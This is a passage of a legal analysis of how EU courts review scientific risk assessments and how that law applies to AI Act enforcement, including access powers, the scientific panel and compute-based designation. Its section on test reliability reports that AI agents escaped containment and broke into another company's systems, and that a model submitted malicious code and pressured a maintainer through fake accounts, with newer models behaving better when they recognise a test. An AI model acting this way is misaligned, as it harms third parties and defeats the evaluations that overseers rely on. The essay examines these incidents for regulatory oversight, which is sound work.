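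Paulini objects that the Court tested only the general adequacy of the disputed rules and did not apply its own standard to each of them. She also criticises it for examining the regulation without considering problems in its application. A European Parliament committee had concluded that the EU's pesticide system was one of the strictest in the world, but that both the regulation and its implementation needed improvement. Leonelli, by contrast, argues that implementation is not a matter of law for the Court to review, so challenging legislation on this ground is useless. The Court's position is easier to defend in a case about validity, since authorities can apply a sound rule badly, but it leaves open which court will examine the bad application.

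### When the Commission does not act

Sometimes the Commission adopts no measure at all. EU legislation on biocides, such as disinfectants and wood preservatives, gave it until 13 December 2013 to adopt scientific criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, saying that it first needed to study the impact of the criteria, and Sweden brought an action for failure to act. In 2015 the General Court ruled for Sweden (T-521/14). It held that the obligation was clear and unconditional, and that even a requirement to carry out an impact assessment would not have excused the delay. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, almost four years late.

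This is consistent with the fipronil judgment. The Commission had chosen to restrict fipronil, so it had to consider the effects of its choice. The legislature, however, had already decided that the EU needed the hormone criteria and had set the deadline. Someone who thinks the Commission should ban a product can seldom rely on such a deadline. The duty of careful examination requires an institution to examine evidence of danger properly, but it does not by itself oblige it to adopt a measure.

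People exposed to a risk also find it hard to bring a case. Sweden could bring both of its cases because Member States do not have to show an interest of their own. A farmworker exposed to paraquat would have struggled to show that the approval was of individual concern, since it affected every other user in the same way. The *Blaise* defendants reached the Court of Justice only because they were on trial for criminal damage.

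Environmental organisations can also ask an EU institution to review its own decision for breaches of environmental law, and then challenge the reply in court. In October 2025 the EU courts ruled that the Commission was wrong to approve France's national agriculture plan, which did not meet requirements on crop rotation. ClientEarth (2025), one of the organisations that brought the case, said this was the first time civil society groups had won in the EU courts because an EU institution had not complied with environmental law. This procedure covers only environmental law, so it would not help a group worried about, for example, an AI model's effect on public security.

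The duty therefore protects people exposed to a product's risks in principle, because it makes careless approvals unlawful as well as careless bans. But these people usually need a government or an organisation to enforce it for them. The importer in *Nölle* could rely on the duty because it had taken part in the investigation and raised specific doubts, whereas people who may fall ill in twenty years' time rarely take part in a product's approval.

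### Whether judges can say that protection is insufficient

Even when such a claim reaches court, Leonelli argues that judges cannot give the precautionary principle full effect. She concludes from the paraquat and scrapie cases that they follow a "quantitative threshold" approach and avoid asking whether an uncertain risk is socially acceptable, which she considers the principle's central question. An institution can therefore win by showing that it considered the evidence, even if it never seriously justified exposing people to the risk.

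Leonelli does not want judges to answer this question themselves. She considers their approach legally tenable and appropriate, and concludes that legislators and the Commission must ensure that the principle is applied. Events after the glyphosate dispute give her some support, because campaigners achieved more through legislation than the *Blaise* defendants did in court. A European citizens' initiative demanded that public authorities commission the safety studies and publish them. The EU met part of this demand in 2019 with legislation that Paulini also discusses. It requires EFSA to publish the studies behind applications, and lets the Commission ask EFSA to commission studies of its own in exceptional cases of serious controversy.

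Her account may understate the strength of judicial review. Sweden won against the Commission over both paraquat and the hormone criteria, and a court can find that an authority ignored research on Parkinson's disease without judging whether the risk is socially acceptable. Courts show much the same restraint when companies sue. If judges began to decide which risks society should refuse, they would also have to hear companies argue that society should accept more risk.

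This restraint, though equal, affects companies and the public differently. A company knows at once that it has lost a market and can often calculate the loss. Syngenta, for example, claimed at least €367.9 million over the neonicotinoid restrictions. But people harmed by a product that the Commission wrongly left on sale may never learn what made them ill.

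## What a scientific risk assessment of an AI model involves

The AI Act does not mention the precautionary principle. The EU adopted the Act mainly under Article 114 TFEU, which allows common rules for the internal market, whereas the treaty sets out the precautionary principle in its chapter on the environment. A company could therefore argue that the *Pfizer* test applies only to food, chemicals and medicines, and that the Commission cannot use it to act early against an AI model.

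### Whether the *Pfizer* test applies to AI

Even if that argument succeeded, the Commission would still have to assess the risk thoroughly, because the duty of careful examination requires this whatever the subject. Without the precautionary principle, the Commission would also need more proof before acting.

The case for applying the whole test is fairly strong where a model endangers health or safety. The feed rules in *Pfizer* were agricultural legislation, but in *Artegodan* the court called precaution a general principle of Community law that covers risks to "public health, safety and the environment". The Court of Justice also relied on it in *Pillbox 38* (C-477/14, 2016) to uphold internal-market rules restricting electronic cigarettes. The AI Act defines systemic risk to include "reasonably foreseeable" harm, so the legislature evidently did not expect the Commission to wait for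 harm to occur.

However, these cases all concern physical harm. Toxicologists can test whether a dust injures the lungs, but no comparable science can measure how far a chatbot weakens a democracy. The Act is also meant to support innovation, and it sets its own conditions on each of the Commission's powers. Under *Fidenato*, an authority cannot use precaution to bypass a condition that the legislature has set.

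A court could accept both arguments by using precaution to interpret the Act's conditions without replacing them. The established case law would then support the Commission in acting against a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but the Commission would have to rely more on the Act's wording to act against a model that threatens fundamental rights. It would need sound evidence in either case. The Court of Justice required reliable and consistent evidence for the Commission's predictions even in *Tetra Laval*, which was a merger case.

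### The four steps applied to a model

Hazard identification, in which scientists establish what harm something can cause, can be applied fairly well to AI. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main hazards of the most advanced models as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. For each of these, testers can give a model tasks to see what it can do and what it tends to do without instructions.

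Loss of control is the least familiar hazard on the list. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The United Nations General Assembly set up this panel, which is separate from the AI Act's scientific panel. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a goal that differs from what people intended, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

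In Bengio's view, all three came together in the summer of 2026. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser) escaped from a test at the American company OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After this incident, it would hardly be conjecture for the Commission to say that agents can escape containment. How much damage a future escape might do is a separate question. The UN panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will keep control. An assessment under *Pfizer* could reasonably take the same position.

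Hazard characterisation is harder, because for a chemical scientists ask how the harm grows with the dose, and a model has no dose. The nearest equivalent is the time, computing power, tools and permissions that people give the model. The same model may be harmless as a chatbot and dangerous as an agent with internet access and a company's passwords. Its provider can also improve it after release, or a customer can connect it to a tool that did not exist during testing.

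An assessment should therefore state exactly which version of the model the testers used, and with which tools and safeguards. The Commission's classification of titanium dioxide, for example, applied only to powders with a certain share of fine particles. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out the worst it could do. This is a sensible way to measure a hazard, but it assumes a worst case, as the coal tar pitch formula did by assuming that every constituent dissolved completely. The Commission would have to explain how the finding relates to the model that people use.

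The comparison with older products is weakest on exposure. Farmers had used virginiamycin for more than thirty years before the ban, and Danish scientists could follow resistance in chickens from year to year. AI companies often replace their models within months, so nobody has a long record of any one of them. A few months without incident are also poor evidence of safety if the feared event is rare. Exposure can also extend beyond a model's users, as when Hugging Face was the victim of a test that another company was running.

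Rare events make risk characterisation difficult. Suppose testers give an agent 1,000 tasks and it never tries to break into another computer. If the true rate were one attempt in 10,000 tasks, the testers would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing none. They would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If customers then gave the agent 10 million similar tasks a day, it would make about 1,000 attempts daily. Most might fail, but seeing no attempts in 1,000 test tasks could not rule out this rate.

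This calculation assumes that customers' tasks resemble the test tasks, which is doubtful. It also leaves out deliberate misuse, in which a criminal will keep trying until something works. For many AI risks, an honest assessment will give a wide range of probabilities or none at all. *Pfizer* does not prohibit this, and the court accepted divided opinion and missing data on bacitracin zinc. But the Commission would have to describe what it does not know, as van Asselt and Vos recommend, and explain why the remaining evidence is enough for the level of risk it has chosen.

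### How the AI Office can obtain evidence

The companies hold most of the evidence. They know how they trained a model, what their own tests found, and what their monitoring has detected since. Pfizer also knew more about virginiamycin than the Council did, but independent laboratories could buy chickens and test the bacteria. Outsiders can test a released model too, but usually only by sending it questions and reading its answers.

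The AI Office will usually begin by asking for documents. *Article 91* of the AI Act allows the Commission to demand the documentation that the Act requires a provider to draw up, and any further information it needs to check compliance. Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office may talk to the provider informally first.

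The Office can also test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this to check compliance when the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The second ground applies only to models with systemic risk, so if the Commission has not yet established that a model is one, the Office must normally ask for documents and find them inadequate before it can test the model.

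The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access to a model the Commission can request. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may ask to use the model through an API, the interface through which other software sends it requests. It may also demand the source code, the infrastructure that runs the model, and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Its testers may inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The regulation includes every level of access that the company gives its own employees, and does not limit the Commission to these.

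The quality of the assessment depends partly on the tester's access to the model. A tester with API access sees only the answers that the provider's safeguards let through. Access to the weights lets the tester retrain the model slightly to check for dangerous abilities that it does not normally display. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logs of the evaluation, so that the provider cannot learn the questions and prepare its next model for them.

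The AI Act mentions source code but not weights. However, it also refers to "further appropriate technical means and tools", so a company would probably have a weak case that the implementing regulation goes further than the Act allows. It would have a better case that a particular request is excessive, because the regulation requires access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. For example, the Office would find it hard to justify taking a company's weights to check whether its copyright summary is complete.

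### The scientific panel and the outside experts

Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the Member States. The Office may also appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, but does not have to. Under *Alpharma*, the Board's views would not count as scientific advice, however well informed its members were. If the Office does not consult the panel, it will have to get scientific advice elsewhere or show that its own staff's work meets the same standard.

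The panel satisfies most of what the court asked for. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members serve two-year terms in a personal capacity, whereas the national delegates on the feed committee in *Alpharma* represented their governments.

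Nationality still affects who gets a seat on the panel. Each EU country, and each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have at least one member and may have no more than three, provided that qualified people apply and the panel covers the necessary fields. Nationals of these countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 49 members from these countries and 11 from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum. The quotas could exclude a better expert because of their nationality, but a company would struggle to win a case on that ground alone. Under the Munich judgment, the test is whether the experts who worked on the case knew the relevant field. Before relying on a finding about biological weapons, the Commission should therefore be able to name members who worked on it and understand biology.

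During their term, members may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare other interests, including those of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The rule does not bar former employees of AI companies, and the Commission listed industry experience among the panel's strengths. Allowing them is probably unavoidable, because so much of the research takes place inside the companies.

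When choosing outside experts to carry out evaluations, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with AI providers, any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous twelve months, and whether they have done such work for the Commission before. The provider may comment on the choice of expert. This improves on the Munich procedure, in which the university could not address the expert group.

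But the regulation allows the Commission to remove an expert because of a company's comments only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the criteria. The Court of Justice has required much less before annulling a decision. In *August Wolff* (C-680/16 P, 2019), it annulled a Commission decision on a medicine because the expert committee's lead rapporteur worked for the German authority that was fighting the manufacturer in court over the same product. A legitimate doubt about the rapporteur's impartiality, which the committee had not dispelled, was enough without proof of bias. The Commission could therefore follow its own regulation by keeping an expert whose impartiality is in doubt and still have its decision annulled.

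The field is small, so an expert the Commission wants to use may already have taken a position on the case. Bengio is a member of the AI Act's panel and co-chairs the UN panel, which has already published conclusions on the OpenAI incident. Publishing an opinion does not make a scientist biased, and excluding everyone who had done so would leave few experts. Still, if the Commission took a decision against OpenAI over that incident, it would be prudent to have someone other than Bengio lead the scientific work. It would also be prudent to have someone else lead the evaluation of a model if the panel member being considered had helped to prepare a qualified alert about it.

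The panel's independence from the Commission is less secure than its independence from industry. The Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation, chooses which members work on each task, and provides the secretariat jointly through the AI Office and its research centre. The list of members includes an Alessandro Abate. Professor Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford is the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, a post that *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025) reported was still vacant in May 2025. If they are the same person, he advises the Office from both inside and outside. The independence rules concern only AI providers and do not forbid this, but a court might want to know what work he did in each role.

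The panel can limit the Commission's influence by starting work, including qualified alerts, on its own initiative. It can also ask the Commission to request information from a company if a third of the panel's members support doing so. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and may refuse it over data security.

The Commission must publish the panel's opinions unless that would disclose trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. An opinion on a frontier model will often contain such information. *Alpharma* suggests that the Commission should then publish an edited version, since the court refused to count unpublished work as scientific advice. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the company has no right to see the panel's internal documents, so it may be unable to answer a criticism in one of them unless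 the Commission discloses the document or mentions it in its preliminary findings.

### How reliable the tests are

Two investigations from October 2026 show how much a good assessment can still leave uncertain. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined a claim by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The claim was that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of Anthropic's models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

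A conclusion of this kind would have to be reconsidered whenever Anthropic released a more capable model, perhaps several times a year. METR also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. These doubts alone would not justify a precautionary measure, because a danger that nobody can rule out may still be a hypothetical risk. The Commission would need positive evidence, such as an incident or a test in which a model did something dangerous.

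METR saw material that Anthropic had withheld from the published report, and concluded from it that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the AI Office had read only the published report, it would have judged the monitoring too favourably. This is the best practical argument for using the Office's access powers, and a company would struggle to argue that such access is unnecessary if an outside reviewer had already found that it made a difference.

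The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, encountered a different difficulty. During one of its tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario with other models and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were in a test.

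The newer models may really be safer, or they may behave better when they recognise a test. Suppose an older model attacks in 30 of 100 runs and a newer one in 10. If the newer model mentions a test in 60 of its runs and never attacks in those, it attacked in 10 of the other 40, or 25 per cent, which removes most of the apparent improvement. Even that figure could be too low, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

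The difficulty can help or hurt a company. A model that treats a test as a game might attack more readily than it would in real use, although the institute found that telling Claude Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce its attacks. The institute had also given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against cyberattacks, which ordinary users could not do.

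The titanium dioxide case suggests that judges could not determine how far a model's awareness of a test had affected the result, but could annul a decision if the Commission had relied on the test without discussing the problem. In that case, the Court faulted the committee for ignoring clumping. For a careful report, testers would compare runs in which the model mentioned a test with runs in which it did not, and repeat the experiment in a more realistic setting. With access to the model's internal state, they could also look for signs that it recognised the test that do not appear in its answers.

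### The first requests and the Office's staff

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The date of 29 August given in some accounts must be wrong, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, as saying the requests had gone out that week.

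The Office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. These questions are mainly about safeguards, so the answers would help assess exposure more than the hazard itself. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen said the Office had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some.

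Later requests dealt with actual incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' intrusions into other organisations' systems, but that the Office judged the documents insufficient. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the panel contributed questions. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and security. By asking about every breach, the Office may learn whether the known incidents were isolated, which a report on a single incident could not show.

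Article 55 of the Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its use. If a model is on the market, an escape during its development is surely relevant to whether its provider has done this. The companies may reply that the Act does not cover these incidents because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Lawyers quoted by Constantin take this view, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article that called the matter a murky area for enforcement. The exemption is a better defence for a model that the company never released.

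The Office needs staff to analyse the answers, and published figures for their number vary slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36 for the unit that evaluates models. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), a Commission official said the Office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Politis, in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, gave a combined figure of 71 for the two units and expected about 40 more posts in 2027. The official's figure of 38 is the most precise, and the differences are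 too small to matter.

About forty people could thoroughly examine one or two models, but not every update to every frontier model. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The scientific panel adds expertise but little working time, since most of its members have academic jobs. In late November 2026, the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control.

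### What the Office has and what it could have obtained

The case law does not support the AI Office relying only on the documents in its file, even if its assessment is as thorough as those documents allow. In *Pfizer*, the court judged the measure on the facts that the institutions had or should have had. In *Staelen*, the Ombudsman lost partly because it had accepted the Parliament's claim without using its power to demand proof. The AI Office has much stronger powers than the Ombudsman, so a court can expect more of it.

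The Office does not have to use every power before it acts. The Court of Justice rejected Bayer's argument that the Commission should have waited for studies already under way. How much the Office must investigate also depends on urgency. If an agent were breaking into hospital networks, the Office could not spend three months examining the model's weights. But if it had known about a weakness for a year and had asked only for documents, it would need to explain why it had never tested the model.

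A shortage of staff is a weaker excuse than a shortage of time. In *Alpharma*, the court refused to let the institutions rely on organisational difficulties in their own committees, and the Office can hire outside experts when it lacks people. It would be a weak defence for the Commission to say that the Parliament and the Council control its budget, because the Council tried without success to blame the Commission in *Alpharma*, and a company facing a restriction has no influence over which institution underfunds the Office. The institutions in that case could at least rely on other good scientific material, but for many AI models there may be none unless the Office produces it.

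A company might also refuse access and then complain that the assessment was incomplete. Some EU legislation lets an institution decide on the facts available when this happens, but Articles 91 and 92 contain no such rule, and the Act relies on fines instead. A court would probably give the complaint little weight because the company had caused the gap, provided that the Office had asked clearly for what it needed and recorded the refusal. The Office would be in a much weaker position if it had never requested the missing evidence.

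## Designating a model as posing systemic risk

The AI Office can hold a provider to the AI Act's strictest duties only if the model counts as one "with systemic risk". A model with high-impact capabilities has this status automatically, and the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model that its provider should have notified but did not, or a model below the threshold that the Commission considers equivalent to those above it. The Commission has the most to prove in the second case.

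The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, test it by trying to make it misbehave (adversarial testing), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents to the Commission and protect the model from theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). These duties apply even to open-source models, which are exempt from some of the Act's other requirements, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The status does not stop anyone from selling or using the model.

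### The compute presumption

Under Article 51(1)(a), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, a model presents systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission evaluates with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". The Act defines high impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Measuring them is slow and disputable, so Article 51(2) uses training compute as a proxy. The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. The Commission defends this figure as a way to capture the most advanced models, and estimates that training a model with this much compute costs tens of millions of euros.

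Engineers often estimate the compute needed to train a language model by multiplying the number of parameters (the values it learns) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, and by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the total would be just above it. The Act also counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data, so this estimate may be too low.

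Providers reserve computing power in advance, so they usually know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. Article 52 requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or they learn that it will. They may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with the notification that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.

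A provider may want to argue either that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite the compute used to train it, or that the model has them but poses no systemic risk. Article 52(2) mentions only the second argument. But Article 51(2) only presumes high-impact capabilities from training compute, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines let providers contest that presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). This is sensible because the compute figure is meant to indicate capability.

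If the provider notifies the model without objecting, the Act classifies it automatically, and there may be no Commission decision to challenge in court. A provider that wants a court to review the classification should therefore submit its arguments with the notification and, if the Commission rejects them, challenge that rejection. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

### What *ByteDance* says about rebutting a presumption

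The wording of Article 52(2) closely follows the Digital Markets Act, under which the Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it exceeds certain thresholds for size and users. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, exceeded them. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, against a threshold of 45 million. ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 but argued that TikTok was not a gatekeeper. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, received a reply a week later and designated the company on 5 September.

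The General Court (2024) dismissed ByteDance's challenge in *ByteDance v Commission* (T-1077/23). It held that the company bore the burden of proof and had to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions were called into question; raising doubts was not enough. But it also held that the Commission could not demand conclusive evidence or reject an argument merely because it was not expressed in figures. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* recounts that the court found the Commission wrong to dismiss ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant, although this did not change the outcome.

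ByteDance appealed (C-627/24 P). At the hearing in May 2026, Courthouse News reported, it complained that the General Court had in effect made it prove that TikTok was not dominant, when it should only have had to justify a deeper investigation. On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi proposed that the Court of Justice dismiss the appeal. According to Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, Biondi would require a company's arguments to be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses", but would also require the Commission to open a market investigation before rejecting arguments that meet this standard. The opinion does not bind the Court, which has yet to rule.

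Schrepel, who writes on competition law, searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in *ByteDance*, which is one reason for caution in applying it to AI models. Another is that the General Court derived its standard from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in the Digital Markets Act, while Article 52 of the AI Act contains "exceptionally" but not "manifestly". Biondi called the General Court's use of "exceptionally" unfortunate.

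Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission also investigates a company's strong arguments before deciding whether it is a gatekeeper. Article 52 of the AI Act does not provide for such an investigation. The provider must demonstrate at once that its model presents no systemic risk, which is harder than casting doubt on a presumption. A court will probably leave the burden of proof on the provider, as the wording requires. But it should also expect the Commission to examine the arguments fully before rejecting them, because there is no later stage at which to correct a mistake.

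The deadline for submitting evidence could be unfair to AI providers. In Biondi's view, a company must submit all its evidence with the notification. This was manageable for TikTok because it had been operating in the EU for five years, but an AI provider may have to notify a model before it finishes training, when it can only predict the test results. If training finishes before the Commission decides and the model is much weaker than predicted, the Commission should take the actual results into account.

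Another Digital Markets Act case supports this. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026), a press release of 3 June, explains why the General Court annulled the designation of Meta's Marketplace. On 31 July 2023, Meta had limited how many listings each user could publish, which removed the criterion the Commission used to identify business users. The Commission designated Marketplace five weeks later, using data from the previous three years and without concretely analysing the change. The General Court held that the Commission had to rely on the facts as they stood on the day it decided, and that its reasons were inadequate.

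Companies sometimes rebut the presumption. Microsoft's browser Edge met the numerical thresholds, but after a market investigation the Commission accepted that it was not an important gateway, partly because relatively few people used it. Its rival Opera challenged that decision and lost on 2 September 2026, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026), a later press release with the same title. However, the General Court accepted that Opera was directly and individually concerned and could sue. An AI company might therefore be able to challenge a decision not to designate a competitor's model.

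### Whether the Commission may rely on compute alone

It is reasonable to presume systemic risk from training compute, because among models built with similar methods, those trained with more compute are generally more capable. The Council similarly had reason to expect bacitracin zinc to behave like other antibiotics. The legislature itself chose the compute threshold, and the EU courts give the legislature wide discretion. A provider would struggle to show that the choice was manifestly inappropriate, especially because the Act allows providers to rebut the presumption.

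The proxy becomes less accurate as methods improve. A developer may reach the same capabilities with much less compute, so that a model that should be covered falls below the threshold. The most advanced models may also improve so much that the threshold covers models nobody would still call advanced. The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Its guidelines of July 2025 still used 10^25 (European Commission, 2025). By then, its research centre had commissioned expert reports on compute thresholds and on how to categorise models (European Commission, 2025). The Commission would need to examine evidence of this kind before changing the threshold.

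If a provider notifies a model and does not object, the Commission needs only a reliable compute figure to confirm the classification and does not have to test the model. But if the provider submits specific evidence against the presumption, the duty of careful examination requires the Commission to respond seriously, as was required when Nölle proposed Taiwan as the reference country.

The coal tar pitch judgment suggests how to assess such evidence. Suppose a model was trained with twice the threshold amount of compute, and its provider shows that, because the training method was inefficient, this was five times as much as other developers needed for the same test scores. The error in assuming that compute reflects capability is then larger than the margin by which the model exceeds the threshold. The Commission could not reject the argument by repeating the compute figure, but it could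 test the model or explain why the provider's comparison was wrong.

The presumption also concerns only a model's capabilities, and is not evidence that the model has caused harm or is likely to. The Commission can rely on it to require a provider to assess the risks, but cannot use it in place of its own assessment if it later wants to take the model off the market.

### Models that a provider did not notify

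Article 52(1) lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk when nobody has notified it of the model. This covers models the Commission did not know about and models a provider failed to report, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble.

The Commission must first prove that the model's training compute exceeded the threshold that triggers the presumption. If outside researchers estimate that a model took between 8 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 operations to train, the true figure may be below the threshold, so the Commission cannot simply use the higher estimate. It should ask the provider for its training records, or show from tests that the model has high-impact capabilities. Once the Commission has established either fact, the provider has to explain why the model presents no systemic risk.

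The provider still has a right to be heard, although it missed its chance to present arguments "with its notification". That right applies even where the legislation does not mention it, as in the Munich microscope case. Otherwise, a company that honestly miscounted its compute could have its model designated with no chance to contest the decision. The Commission can fine providers for deliberate concealment.

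### The Annex XIII criteria

The Commission can also designate a model under Article 52(4) if it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of models with high-impact capabilities. This is the only way to reach a model that used less compute and does not otherwise meet the capability test. The Commission must take account of the seven criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
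- the compute used for training, or related figures such as its cost, duration or energy consumption
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
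- the number of registered end users

The annex does not weight the criteria, and the Act's preamble calls for an overall assessment of them. A model with few parameters can therefore qualify if its test results are good enough. But the Commission should not rely on two criteria that support designation and ignore the other five. The Commission can update the list of criteria by delegated act.

When designating a model, the Commission bears the burden of proof on everything except the one criterion that the presumption about business users establishes. If 10,000 companies use a model to tidy up their meeting notes, the model has a wide reach, but this alone does not show that it presents a risk specific to the most capable models, which the Act's definition of systemic risk requires.

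It is less clear what the model must be equivalent to. High-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission accepts that the models in this category may change as the technology advances. On a strict reading, the Commission would have to show that a model matches the best in the world at the time. A model able to hack into hospital computer systems would then become harder to designate each time someone released a better model, although it would be no less dangerous. The preamble supports a more practical reading, because it refers to capabilities equivalent to those that the threshold captures. The Commission could then compare a small model with others trained with about 10^25 operations. This second reading is stronger, but the Commission should obtain both comparisons in case a court disagrees.

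Most of the criteria measure size, ability and reach, and none covers safeguards. A provider may argue that its model presents no risk because it refuses to help with cyberattacks, and under the pitch judgment the Commission cannot ignore a relevant fact just because a list omits it. But safeguards should rarely defeat a designation. One purpose of the status is to make the provider maintain and test its safeguards. Otherwise, a provider could escape that duty by having safeguards on the day of the decision and removing them afterwards.

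### Qualified alerts

The scientific panel can prompt the Commission to act by sending the AI Office a qualified alert. Under Article 90, it may do so when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level (point (a)) or meets the conditions in Article 51 (point (b)). The alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and name a contact at the provider.

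Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model after an alert under point (a), which concerns a concrete risk, but does not mention alerts under point (b), which seem intended for designation. This omission matters little in practice because the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. If it acts after an alert under point (b), it would be prudent to cite that power in its decision.

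At least 31 of the panel's 60 members, a simple majority, must support an alert. Under rules the European Commission adopted in 2025, the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model, take other measures or close the alert. The two weeks start only once the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information before then. It must inform the AI Board before it launches a measure. If it goes ahead, a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise the Commission.

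Two weeks is enough to decide whether an alert, which records a suspicion, deserves investigation. It will seldom be enough to designate a model, but the rules do not require designation in that time. A majority of 31 does not show that any of the voters understood the subject, so the Commission should know which members did the analysis and what they tested.

The Office must state its reasons when it refuses the panel's request to obtain information from a provider, but the rules do not expressly require reasons when it closes an alert, which is the more serious decision. The court's reasoning in *Pfizer* fits this situation well, although the case does not settle the point because it concerned an institution that adopted a measure against its advisers' opinion. If 31 independent experts warn of a specific danger and the Office disagrees, it should record a scientific explanation. Without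 one, nobody could later tell whether the Office examined the warning or lacked the staff to follow it up.

### How full the assessment must be

A provider cannot expect the Commission to prepare a designation as thoroughly as a recall, because designation does not ban the model. But the lighter consequences do not reduce the care required. The courts annulled the Commission's decisions on coal tar pitch and titanium dioxide, even though those decisions also classified the substances without banning them.

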